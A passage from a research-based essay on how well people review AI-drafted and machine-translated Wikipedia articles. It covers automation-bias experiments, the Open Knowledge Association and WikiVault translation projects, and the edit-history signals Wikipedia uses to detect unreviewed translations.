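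The editors chose suggestions fairly well. Other community members graded the accepted suggestions 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for descriptions written by people. The graders would have reverted 2.3% of the accepted suggestions, compared with 15% of the descriptions that editors wrote without seeing a suggestion. Suggestions accepted by editors with more than 50 edits averaged 4.4, while those accepted by less experienced editors averaged 3.6.

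This is encouraging for supporters of reviewed drafts, but checking three words about Yukon against the article on the same screen is easier than checking a whole drafted article. The pilot also had no planted errors, so it can't show what share of bad suggestions the editors caught.

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024) had ten experienced editors rate articles generated by STORM, rather than look for known faults in them. While developing their contradiction finder, Semnani and colleagues saw that people were generally good at judging whether two statements conflicted, but struggled to find the pages that might contradict a given fact. If the same is true of drafts, Joel's advantage over Marta is mainly that he opens the right page.

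### When reviewers do well

Some experiments with doctors had much better results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the purest form of automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but seemed to make the errors worse.

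These pathologists could see the evidence and were making their own diagnosis, with the AI's answer as a second opinion. Joel, who has the town history open at the right page, is closer to their position than Marta, who has only the AI's answer.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the evidence in view. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

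| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The first ten mammograms, which came with correct suggestions, may matter most for Wikipedia, because an editor whose first ten drafts all check out has been prepared in much the same way.

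### Citations that persuade

Model-written articles come with footnotes, and one experiment suggests that sources can both help and mislead the same reader. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answers.

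Overall, the model helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

The groups are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder. A source can also support a wrong answer, in which case the physician read it correctly and was still misled. But the gap is large enough to worry anyone who hopes footnotes will make reviewers more skeptical. A plausible source after every sentence could lead an editor to give up a correct belief.

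### Why people accept what they should question

This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A reviewer who leaves "busiest in the county" in the Ormsley article makes an error of commission, while one who never learns that the arts centre closed makes an error of omission. The drafts in the doctors' experiment could lead to both, since two contained wrong details and two didn't mention an emergency.

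People can over-rely on a system without being lazy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes an older review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that attributed over-reliance to how people allocate attention. People can't attend to everything, so they attend less to whatever usually works. Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant as they went along, because most of the drafts were fine.

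The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favorably. On Wikipedia, a reviewer can accept a sentence without any work but may have to find another source to replace it.

Anchoring is a related problem, in which people start from an answer they've been given and don't move far enough from it. Suppose Joel opens page 112 with the draft's sentence in mind, looks for "busiest", and finds it. Someone who read the page first and wrote their own summary would be less likely to mistake a record year for a county record.

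*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how people answered questions with a model's help, varying whether its answer came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only its answer got 21.8% of the questions right. Adding an explanation lowered this to 17.2%. The researchers argue that people without the time or expertise to check an explanation rely on superficial cues such as fluency, and models write very fluently.

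Fluent prose could plausibly make automation bias worse than a bare score or category would, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no studies that tested this directly.

### Crowdworkers prefer the model's edits

In *Seeing Like an AI*, a study of Wikipedia's neutrality rule, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) took sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased and rewritten, and had GPT-4 rewrite the same sentences. They then asked 147 American crowdworkers to compare the two versions by reading alone, without knowing who had written which. Each participant judged ten pairs after a short lesson on neutral language.

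The crowdworkers chose the model's version as more neutral about 70% of the time, and as more fluent 61% of the time.

An editor typically changed about four words, mostly by deleting, while GPT-4 changed about 14 and added more than it removed. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Many of its other changes were to grammar and style, which may have influenced the crowdworkers even when they were supposed to be judging neutrality.

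The editor deleted "noted" from one sentence mentioning the photographer Mathew Brady. One of GPT-4's two versions also deleted it but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and just as flattering.

The editors weren't always right, either. One editor changed a statement that an herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "treats" them, which is a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in the other. Some of the crowdworkers' choices were probably correct.

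The crowdworkers saw neither the sources nor the rest of the article, so they could reasonably judge loaded language but couldn't tell whether a new phrase was true. They were also closer to Wikipedia's readers than to its editors, so experienced editors might have chosen differently. A reviewer like Marta who judges only by reading can likewise prefer a version because someone has polished it.

### Fewer errors, and a larger share missed

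Better models should leave fewer errors for reviewers to find, but people are worse at finding things that are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students knew the proportion in advance, which seems to have contributed to the misses, because people who expect few targets become readier to answer "no".

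Majority votes of seven students did worse than individuals at the 10% rate. If each person has a 48.9% chance of recognizing a cancerous cell, a majority of three has a chance of just over 48%, and larger groups do worse still. But Wikipedia doesn't usually settle facts by majority vote, and a single editor can fix a wrong date. If three reviewers each missed 51.1% of errors independently, all three would miss only about 13%. In practice their misses would overlap, because an error that looks right to one reader tends to look right to others.

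The 51.1% figure doesn't apply to article review, because checking a claim means comparing two passages, whereas cells can be classified at a glance. The lung pathology trial is another reason for caution. The AI there was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, and the pathologists mostly weren't misled, perhaps because they were diagnosing each sample rather than watching for rare AI mistakes.

People may also choose to check less when a model is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the worse one. This effect came mainly from the experienced recruiters.

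Dell'Acqua's model explains how this can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and careful work always gives the right answer but takes effort that subtracts 0.05 from that value. If the AI's advice is 90% reliable, careful work is the better choice, because its net value is 0.95 compared with 0.90 for following the advice, and every decision is correct. If the advice is 97% reliable, following it is the better choice, and 3% of decisions are wrong.

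An encyclopedia's accuracy depends on how many errors remain after review. That number can fall even when reviewers miss a larger share of errors, if the drafts contain fewer to begin with. Suppose an older model makes 20 errors in 100 claims and a reviewer misses 30% of them, leaving six. If a newer model makes five errors in 100 claims and the reviewer misses 60% of them, three remain.

A better model makes the published text worse only if the share of errors the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. The average doctor in the 2025 study missed two-thirds of the errors. Once a model has cut its errors by more than a third, a reviewer like that will leave fewer errors than before, even if they miss every one. If a reviewer misses only one error in ten, the model would have to cut its errors by more than 90% before that person could stop checking without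 making the article worse. The danger of better models is therefore greatest for editors who miss few errors, like Joel.

The number of errors that reviewers miss also depends on how many drafts are submitted. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency receives three times as many applications because of AI, and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The same could happen at Wikipedia if better models led more people to submit drafts.

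Checking also gets more tedious as drafts become more accurate. At four minutes a claim, an editor finds an error every 20 minutes if one claim in five is bad, but every three hours and 20 minutes if one in 50 is. *Flow-by-Flow* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Wikipedia can't offer its reviewers more pay because they are volunteers.

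*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up ten hours. A full check then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are faulty (27 divided by 600). To apply this rule, a reviewer has to know the true rate. In the same paper's experiment, AI reviewers who were told that 3% of drafts were faulty, when the real figure was 30%, looked up 7.2 fewer facts per draft. The result is weak evidence about people, but it matters to any editor who asks a second model to check the first.

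### What helps, and what it costs

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which over-reliance fell when people had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. This does not fully prevent over-reliance, since the dermatology physicians also answered first and still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when the model was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or second.

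To form their own judgment first, reviewers of an article would have to read the sources and note the main facts before opening the draft. This should help them notice omissions as well as avoid anchoring on the draft. But it takes up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

Another approach is to show people sources without the model's explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants with sources alone got 31.8% of questions right when the model was wrong, compared with 23.1% for those who had sources and an explanation. That was the best result of the four conditions, but participants still got more than two-thirds of these questions wrong. The researchers warn that leaving out the explanation can lower overall accuracy when a model is much more accurate than its users, because people also reject more correct answers.

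A stricter rule would require a supporting passage for each claim. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out alone. A quotation from page 112 beside the claim about the county would make the claim easier to check, but an explanation of why it is plausible would not. The expected benefit for article review is inferred from other tasks, and the physicians who trusted a wrong answer because of its citations are a reason to test the rule before relying on it.

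Highlighting uncertain claims might lead editors to neglect the claims without highlights. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025), a study of clinicians, suggests this risk. In selective prediction, the AI withholds its answer when it is unsure. Wrong advice did less harm overall, but the clinicians missed more cases that needed attention.

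An interface that slowed acceptance could help, for instance by requiring an editor to open a source before approving a sentence. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that it would backfire if it also slowed corrections.

Reviewers can also practice on material with more errors than they will see in real work. Epping and colleagues tried this on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels, but for some participants they made up half of the images that came with feedback. These participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Wikipedia could do something similar by adding drafts with planted errors to reviewers' work, which would also show how well individual editors check.

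*Beyond the Chat* reported the largest measured improvement in text editing. In its second task, a warning appeared whenever a suggestion contained new information, and a button offered web searches to check it. Participants kept out 43.5% of the false suggestions, up from 23.4% in the first task. They all seem to have done the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gain. When someone then audited the finished email in a separate session, with the chatbot's contributions highlighted, editing and auditing together caught 73% of the false suggestions.

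Each check took 44 seconds on average, so checking a 60-claim article at that speed would take 44 minutes. But these were quick web searches about tourist destinations, and checking a claim against a library book would take far longer. In an article that a model has written from scratch, all the information is new, so the warning would appear on every claim. The audit would still be useful, but it requires a second session of careful work on every draft, and Wikipedia already has too few patrollers for the first session.

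## Two translation projects that relied on human review

The experiments tested reviewers on small sets of drafts, usually for a few hours at most. Two translation projects relied on human review for much longer, across thousands of real Wikipedia articles. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss nonprofit, pays people to translate articles between language editions using language models. WikiVault is a tool built within Korean Wikipedia, mainly for translating English articles. Both projects told the person publishing a translation to review it.

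### How OKA's translators work

Jonathan Zimmermann announced OKA to Wikipedia editors in October 2022. In January 2026 he told them that more than 80 OKA editors had created over 13,000 articles, 4,800 of them on English Wikipedia. His comments come from a discussion on an administrators' noticeboard, which the search service Kagi (2026) saved.

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* quotes an OKA job posting that offers $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. Lebleu, the AI cleanup project's co-founder, calculated that a full-time translator would earn about $2.29 an hour. Zimmermann replied that this was the trial rate, that regular translators received up to $452 and mentors up to $634, and that all these amounts were above the minimum wage where the translators lived.

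The expected pace probably affects the quality of review more than the wage does. Publishing 5 to 20 articles in 40 hours leaves two to eight hours for each. When OKA studied its own work in late 2025, translators spent 1,068 hours on 119 articles, or about nine hours each, according to Zimmermann's article *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). The articles in the study may have been unusually long, and Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour, with no quotas or bonuses for volume. Still, a new translator who read the posting could easily conclude that nine hours was too slow.

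OKA's *Instructions for editors* says that its recruits usually have no experience of editing Wikipedia. They choose an article, paste its code into Claude or ChatGPT with a prompt, and copy the translation into a draft. Then they proofread it, check every link and reference by hand, and make sure the model hasn't invented anything. The prompt tells the model not to add text that isn't in the original.

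The instructions also say that "perfect is the enemy of good" and that other editors will help fix typos and minor errors over time. Translators should "briefly check" that a source supports the statement if it isn't behind a paywall, which is much less checking than Joel did for the Alder Street Baths.

Because OKA's translators are paid, they must submit new English Wikipedia articles to volunteer reviewers, and the wait can last three months. But one of these reviewers told the noticeboard that he had accepted a few OKA articles without looking specifically for translation problems, which he thought were outside his role. So a translation could pass two human reviews without anyone comparing it closely with the original.

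### What editors found

English Wikipedia editors had complained about OKA since 2022, mainly about poor English, duplicate articles and translations that nobody seemed to have read. By January 2026 they were finding invented content too. One translation had a passage under the heading "River transport", although that section of the French article was empty.

Another draft described the origins of the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, and cited page 147 of a book. Lebleu opened the book and found that page 147 listed families from Cadelac to Cado. The family appeared on page 114, which contained nothing about the origin in the draft.

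To see whether these were isolated cases, Lebleu spot-checked the first few translations on a list and found more errors. Some translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs with citations to unrelated material. The check suggests that the problem went beyond the examples editors had complained about, but it covered too few articles to reliably estimate an error rate for thousands.

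Zimmermann acknowledged to 404 Media that "errors absolutely do occur" but called the problem cases outliers. Some involved unusually high output for the hours worked, which he said should have been a warning sign. He blamed individual enthusiasm rather than pressure from OKA. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, he wrote that editors had flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles OKA had published, and that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or suspensions.

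The 1% figure includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported. As one editor pointed out on the noticeboard, nobody had systematically checked all the translations, and most of what the cleanup project finds has gone unnoticed for months or years.

Another editor had put a warning tag on a passage with fabricated sources, and Zimmermann himself removed the tag because he misunderstood whether the passage was a translation or an addition. He later took responsibility for the mistake. After someone removed the passage, another fabricated source remained elsewhere in the article.

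OKA's study of the 119 articles is better evidence that its translators do substantial work. They changed 27% of the model's text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the model had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Only 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

That last figure also suggests why review is hard. In a draft with 40 errors, about two would change the meaning. A translator could fix the other 38, feel the review was thorough, and publish both serious errors. The study counted only the errors that translators corrected, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

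### Four warnings, then a block

Several editors wanted to stop OKA's translators from editing articles directly. Others said the project filled real gaps and that the reported errors were few. The editors settled on a rule for individual translators. If a translator receives four correctly applied warnings within six months for content that fails verification, editors will block the translator if they find another example. They may then presumptively delete the translator's work, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

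A translator can publish many bad articles before reaching the limit. If other editors notice one in ten, they would find five only after the translator had published about 50, on average. In theory, OKA's own rule is stricter, since a second formal warning usually ends a translator's funding. But OKA decides when to give those warnings, and it often learns of problems from Wikipedia's volunteers.

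Zimmermann said the findings had persuaded him to invest more in verification, even if it made the work less efficient. He told 404 Media that translators would have to run each finished draft through a second model, prompted to look for omissions and discrepancies. He said early results suggested that this was "highly effective" at finding possible problems, but he agreed that a model checking another model can fail and said the manual review would remain. OKA was also considering having translators review one another's work before publication.

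Zimmermann thought the most serious case came from a translator who had added material that wasn't in the original. He concluded that the main risk arises when translators act as editors by filling gaps or drawing inferences. In response, OKA told translators not to translate any sentence unless they had manually checked that its inline sources clearly supported it.

OKA's earlier guidance had encouraged some of this gap-filling. English Wikipedia often requires more footnotes than other editions, so the instructions describe finding new sources as a large part of the job. A newcomer using a model to finish an article might accept the first source that seems to fit a paragraph without a footnote.

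### How WikiVault works

Korean Wikipedia had a different reason to want machine translation. According to one of its editors, it has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Korean sources are also scarce on many subjects, so translation is one of the main ways to add articles.

According to Wikipedia's WikiVault page, Ted Yoo, a Korean Wikipedia editor, developed the tool with support from the local Wikimedia association. The main account of its use is *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, by Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026). Yoo therefore co-wrote this study of his own tool, though the study's figures come from Wikipedia's public data.

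To translate an article, an editor selects all or part of the English text. WikiVault finds Korean equivalents for links and templates, has a model translate the text, and repairs the formatting. The editor sees the English and Korean versions side by side, and can edit either one and publish directly. A separate function searches the web and drafts a new article with citations.

The developers added three safeguards:

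- **A review notice.** The association's staff and other editors wanted to make clear that users were responsible for the results. According to grapesurgeon, in *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*, a message at the bottom of the opening screen says that the user must verify translated text.
- **An opt-in setting.** Registered users have to turn the tool on in their preferences. One editor called this a deliberate "hurdle", meant to stop people from quickly creating many articles and leaving the cleanup to others.
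- **An edit tag.** The software adds a "wikivault" label to each edit in the page's history. Users can get around it, but most of the tool's use remained visible.

None of these requires the user to review anything. Someone can turn on the tool, see the notice, and publish a translation without reading it, with the tag correctly attached.

### What 55 editors produced

Song and colleagues studied WikiVault from its release in spring 2025 to 23 February 2026. Only 55 editors used it, and nearly 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried it.

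| Measure | WikiVault's share of Korean Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Edits | 0.63% |
| New articles | 11.1% (7,607) |
| Added text | 27.0% |

From July 2025, when the researchers could first reliably tell WikiVault's functions apart, translation accounted for 98.6% of its edits to existing articles and 99.3% of the articles it created.

An average of 20.5 people used WikiVault each month, so each active user created about 38 articles a month on average. If each article took nine hours, as it did for OKA's translators, that would be about 340 hours of work a month, equivalent to two full-time jobs. This comparison is rough because WikiVault does more of the formatting and its users have more experience. But even at two hours per article, the average user would have spent 76 hours a month on new articles alone.

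Song and colleagues interviewed ten of the 55 and found that they reviewed in very different ways. One compared the English article with both WikiVault's translation and Google Translate's before deciding what to change. Another read the English and Korean side by side, but saw little need for extensive review because the output was hard to distinguish from their own translations.

A third editor usually published the articles first and planned to review them later. "I publish them first, put the translation review on my personal queue," the editor said.

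The editor who compared three versions had less than a year's experience on Korean Wikipedia, while the one who published before reviewing had more than ten years. Long experience therefore doesn't guarantee review before publication, though ten interviews are too few to show which habit is more common among experienced editors.

Editors who compare a translation closely with the English article may still not check the article's sources. The editor who published first generally didn't question English Wikipedia's references. The one who read side by side checked sources that were freely available online, but said that library books were often hard to get from Korea and "you have to trust it". A faithful translation therefore repeats any mistakes in the English article, including unsupported claims like those Walden and colleagues found in biographies.

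### The backlog and the daily limit

Korean Wikipedia already had a category for translations awaiting review, and volunteers had sometimes organized events to fix them. WikiVault produced articles faster than these volunteers could fix them. One editor told the researchers that 3,366 articles remained in the category, though some may not have come from WikiVault because the category covered unreviewed translations in general.

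A backlog this large can build up even while reviewers keep working. WikiVault's users created about 25 articles a day. If reviewers had cleared 15 a day, the backlog would have grown by ten a day and reached 3,000 in ten months.

Editors first tried to get more translations reviewed by creating a separate category for WikiVault's unreviewed translations and forming a team to work through it. When the backlog persisted, they turned to limiting new translations. One editor, who feared that someone would propose banning AI altogether, suggested capping each user's daily translations and letting administrators withdraw access from people who misused the tool. On 23 February 2026, after a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit on each user's requests to WikiVault.

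The study's data end on the same day, so they can't show whether the limit worked. The limit should slow the growth of the backlog, but it doesn't make anyone review an article. Editors can still publish articles before reviewing them every day, up to the limit.

The community could set this limit because the translations passed through a tool it controlled. If Korean editors switch to an outside chatbot, the limit won't apply and the tag won't appear.

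### What happened to the articles afterwards

Song and colleagues also tested whether WikiVault changed how people later edited the articles. They matched 1,767 existing articles edited with WikiVault to articles never edited with it that were similar in age, topic, length, readership and recent editing. They also matched 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to others that were created in the same week, covered the same broad topic and had an English counterpart.

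| Chance of the event in the following week, compared with matched articles | Existing articles changed with WikiVault | New articles created with WikiVault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than a bot edits the article | 8.2 percentage points higher | 1.9 points lower |
| An edit removes some content | 5.4 points higher | 2.0 points higher |

For existing articles, both differences shrank quickly and were no longer statistically significant by the fourth week. For new articles, the largest difference was in the week of creation, when the WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have content removed. Later differences were small.

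Later edits to an article don't show directly whether anyone compared the text with the original. Someone may have edited it only to add a category or fix a link, and a reviewer who checks every sentence and finds nothing wrong has no reason to edit.

Removed content is just as ambiguous, because an editor may have deleted an invented claim or just a broken template. The new WikiVault articles were also 68% longer at creation than their matches, so they had more text to cut.

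Both measures can make careful editors look careless. The editor who compared three versions before publishing would make few later edits, but so would someone who never looked at the article again. The editor who published before checking would make more if they eventually got to the articles in their queue. Twelve weeks after creation, the WikiVault articles were still 65% longer than their matches, but the text may have survived either because it was good or because nobody had checked it.

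### Experience, pay and who did the cleanup

OKA mostly recruited newcomers and paid them, while WikiVault's users were mostly experienced volunteers. In both projects, people published translations without adequate review. Neither pay nor inexperience can be the only cause, since WikiVault's volunteers also produced translations faster than their reviewers could check them. Inexperience probably made OKA's errors worse, though, because many of the editors who complained doubted that the translators' English was good enough to spot them.

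The two communities also had different information. OKA requires translators to disclose their funding on their user pages, mark translated text in their edit summaries, and tag each article's talk page, but an editor who had followed the project for years said that many articles had no tag. WikiVault's software applied its tag automatically, so Korean editors could count the articles, identify the unreviewed ones, and use those figures to debate a limit. English Wikipedia's editors had to base their case on individual complaints and a spot check.

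Volunteers who had never agreed to OKA's project did much of the cleanup. Zimmermann confirmed that he hadn't consulted English Wikipedia's editors before starting it. The translators also risked losing both their accounts and their income. One editor objected that OKA made its low-paid translators bear the punishment without promising them more training. Zimmermann replied that OKA already provided training and mentoring, and that a pattern of errors would be his responsibility.

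WikiVault's developers also released their tool without first asking the wider community. They feared an "exhausting and unproductive" argument about AI and planned to withdraw the tool if the response was bad. But they built it for their own edition, whose editors could change the rules when the work became too much. The work was still shared unevenly, because editors who never used WikiVault could end up reviewing articles by people who did.

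### An original to compare with

Translation should be one of the easier kinds of model output to review. Someone who reads both languages can compare the translation with the original sentence by sentence and notice anything the model has added or left out. This comparison would have exposed the invented passage on river transport without any need to consult other sources. An editor reviewing a newly generated article has no original to compare it with, and has to find and read the sources to learn what it should say.

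At an event on Korean food, an experienced editor used WikiVault's drafting function for an article on gochujang-jjigae, a stew made with chili paste. The draft helped with the structure, but it relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia wouldn't accept, so the editor "basically had to start from scratch in finding the sources". Another experienced editor often discarded such drafts because their references were unreliable.

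## What edit histories, timing and AI detectors reveal about a reviewer

WikiVault's edit tag shows which tool produced a translation, but not whether anyone read it before publication. To find out, editors have to look at other traces, such as how quickly someone published or how much of the draft they changed. A few of these traces can show that nobody reviewed a text, but none can show that somebody did, because most of Joel's work is reading, which doesn't change the page. Collecting these traces also means collecting data about people, most of whom use pseudonyms.

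### How quickly the articles appeared

Volunteers in the AI cleanup project would be suspicious if five articles of several thousand words appeared in five minutes, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), which summarizes Lebleu's interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. A 3,000-word article with as many claims per word as the Ormsley passage contains about 350 claims. Checking them at four minutes each would take about 23 hours, so checking five such articles would take roughly three weeks of full-time work.

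Nobody could have reviewed those articles in those five minutes, but someone could have reviewed them earlier, because the edit history records only when an editor saves a page. Joel could check five articles over a winter, keep them on his own computer, and publish them all in one evening. His edit history would look the same as that of someone who had pasted in five unreviewed drafts.

A long gap between saves is even weaker evidence of review. An editor who saves the first half of an article at noon and the second half at 9 p.m. may have spent the afternoon checking sources or doing something unrelated.

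Content Translation, the Wikimedia Foundation's tool for translating articles between language editions, has better timing data. It inserts a machine translation for the user to correct and records when the user started. Some translation contests had led people to carelessly publish large amounts of text, so engineers added a waiting period, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Limit the publication of fast unreviewed translations*. The expected minimum is one minute of work per paragraph, capped at ten minutes. Someone who publishes a ten-paragraph article after 30 seconds has to wait before starting another.

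The standard is very low for long articles. A user can translate 40 paragraphs in ten minutes, at 15 seconds each, without triggering the wait.

The warning about fast, unreviewed translations has also interrupted translators who were about to spend more time on their work, as the limit was meant to encourage. Some publish a first version and then use the tool to continue the same article, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adjust the limit for the publication of fast unreviewed translations*.

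The limit stopped people from starting new translations but not from publishing ones they had already opened. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block publishing of fast unreviewed translations* describes about 11,000 translations that appeared on Hausa Wikipedia in 14 days, mostly from a single user. That is about one every two minutes, day and night. They also carried a tag for a high share of unmodified machine translation. Given the pace and the tag, it is safe to conclude that hardly any were properly reviewed before publication.

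Edit times are already public, so using them as evidence requires no new data. But months of edit times can suggest when a person sleeps and which time zone they live in. A pseudonymous editor who writes about their own government may not want anyone to compile that information.

### How much of the draft changed

Content Translation also compares what the user publishes with the machine translation it supplied. In 2019 it warned users when at least 80% of any paragraph was unmodified, and put the article in a tracking category if they published it anyway. It refused to publish an article that was at least 99% unmodified. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make more strict the check for unmodified content for the whole document*, the 99% limit was meant to stop the clearest cases of vandalism.

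A later proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would simplify the rules by judging the article as a whole. It would be stricter with anyone who had a translation deleted in the past 30 days, and each community could adjust the default percentages.

| Machine translation left unmodified | Most users | Users with a recent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 85% | Can publish | Can publish |
| 85% to 95% | Can publish, with a warning and a tag for reviewers | Cannot publish |
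| Over 95% | Cannot publish | Cannot publish |

A user who thinks a paragraph is already good could mark its warning as resolved, and the tool would then count a paragraph that is 90% unmodified as 85% unmodified. Users with a recent deletion would not get this allowance.

The study of OKA's translators shows that such percentages can be a poor measure of a review's quality. The translators left about 73% of the model's text unmodified. If Content Translation measured their work the same way, it would easily pass the default limit but fail the 70% limit that engineers' tickets on Wikimedia Phabricator list for the Chinese, Assamese, Indonesian and Telugu editions.

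If all their corrections were about the same length, fixing only the 5 to 6% of errors that changed the meaning would have altered about 1.5% of the text. A translator who fixed every serious error but left the style alone would therefore be unable to publish, even though one who fixed only the style could.

A Serbian translator ran into this problem in April 2025, when the tool blocked him from publishing an article because the machine translation was 100% unmodified. He asked whether he was supposed to make superficial changes to a translation that was already good enough. A developer conceded that "the tool itself doesn't know how good the machine translation is", and that the restriction seems counterintuitive as translation improves (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Translator claims 100% of text of the article is not translated*). But another Serbian speaker had found mistakes in the translation.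 The translator also said that he usually corrected only the most noticeable errors before publishing and fixed the rest afterward. The limit stopped a text that needed more work, although the percentage couldn't have shown that.

Indonesian editors made the opposite complaint in 2019. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia*, they argued that people changed enough words to get past the limit but left wrong or unnatural sentences in place. An administrator had just deleted one such article, on the medieval kingdom of al-Abwab. The editors wanted machine translation turned off. Engineers instead planned to block articles in which more than 30% of the machine translation was unmodified, and later tickets set the limit at 40% and then 70%.

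Even the percentage is hard to calculate. The engineers' list of problems includes sentences where the translator has only reordered the words, and languages that don't put spaces between words. A mathematical formula should stay the same in translation, so leaving it unchanged can make a careful translator seem to have done no work.

It isn't clear how well the limits work. Neisler and Velaga, analysts at the Foundation, found in *Deletion statistics comparison* that in April to June 2024 editors deleted 4.7% of the articles made with Content Translation and 11.5% of those made without it. The tool's articles had the lower overall deletion rate in every quarter reported since 2021. The pattern reversed on some Wikipedias, including the Uzbek edition, where editors deleted 13.3% of more than 15,000 translations and 2.8% of other new articles.

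These figures don't isolate the effect of the limits. A translated article covers a subject that another edition has already accepted, which should make deletion less likely whether or not anyone reviewed the translation. *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles* lists other possible influences, including the quality of the source article and whether it was the translator's first edit.

A low deletion rate can also mean that nobody has checked the articles. When the Indonesian editors complained, an engineer replied that in 2018 their edition had deleted 9% of articles made with the tool and 12.6% of those written from scratch. The editors answered that they didn't have time to check everything. The engineer then found that 60 of 116 recent translations were still waiting for a patroller to check them.

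Software can measure how much an editor changed a draft only if it has kept the original. Content Translation has the original because it supplied the text. To measure changes to a ChatGPT draft, Wikipedia would have to ask editors for the draft, and perhaps for the conversation it came from.

### Pasted text

Paste Check, another Foundation tool, shows newer editors a question about text they have pasted into an article, mainly to prevent copyright violations. According to testing instructions on Wikimedia Phabricator, the question appears when someone pastes at least 50 characters, unless the text comes from Google Docs, LibreOffice or Microsoft Word. The editor can keep or remove the text, and the software tags the edit to show that the question appeared.

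The Foundation tested Paste Check on 22 Wikipedias between 9 October and 28 November 2025. Some newer editors saw the question when they pasted text, while a control group did not. The Foundation's results on Wikimedia Phabricator show how often other editors reverted (undid) the resulting edits.

| Edits that others reverted | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5% | 8.6% |
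| Desktop | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| Mobile web | 15.5% | 18.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The Foundation's analyst estimated an 85.6% probability that the question reduced reverts overall, below the 95% the team required. The question seems to have done little harm, since people finished their edits almost as often as before. But reverts are a weak measure of review. The false claim about the Alder Street Baths could easily go unreverted for the first 48 hours, because a patroller would have to open the town history to notice it.

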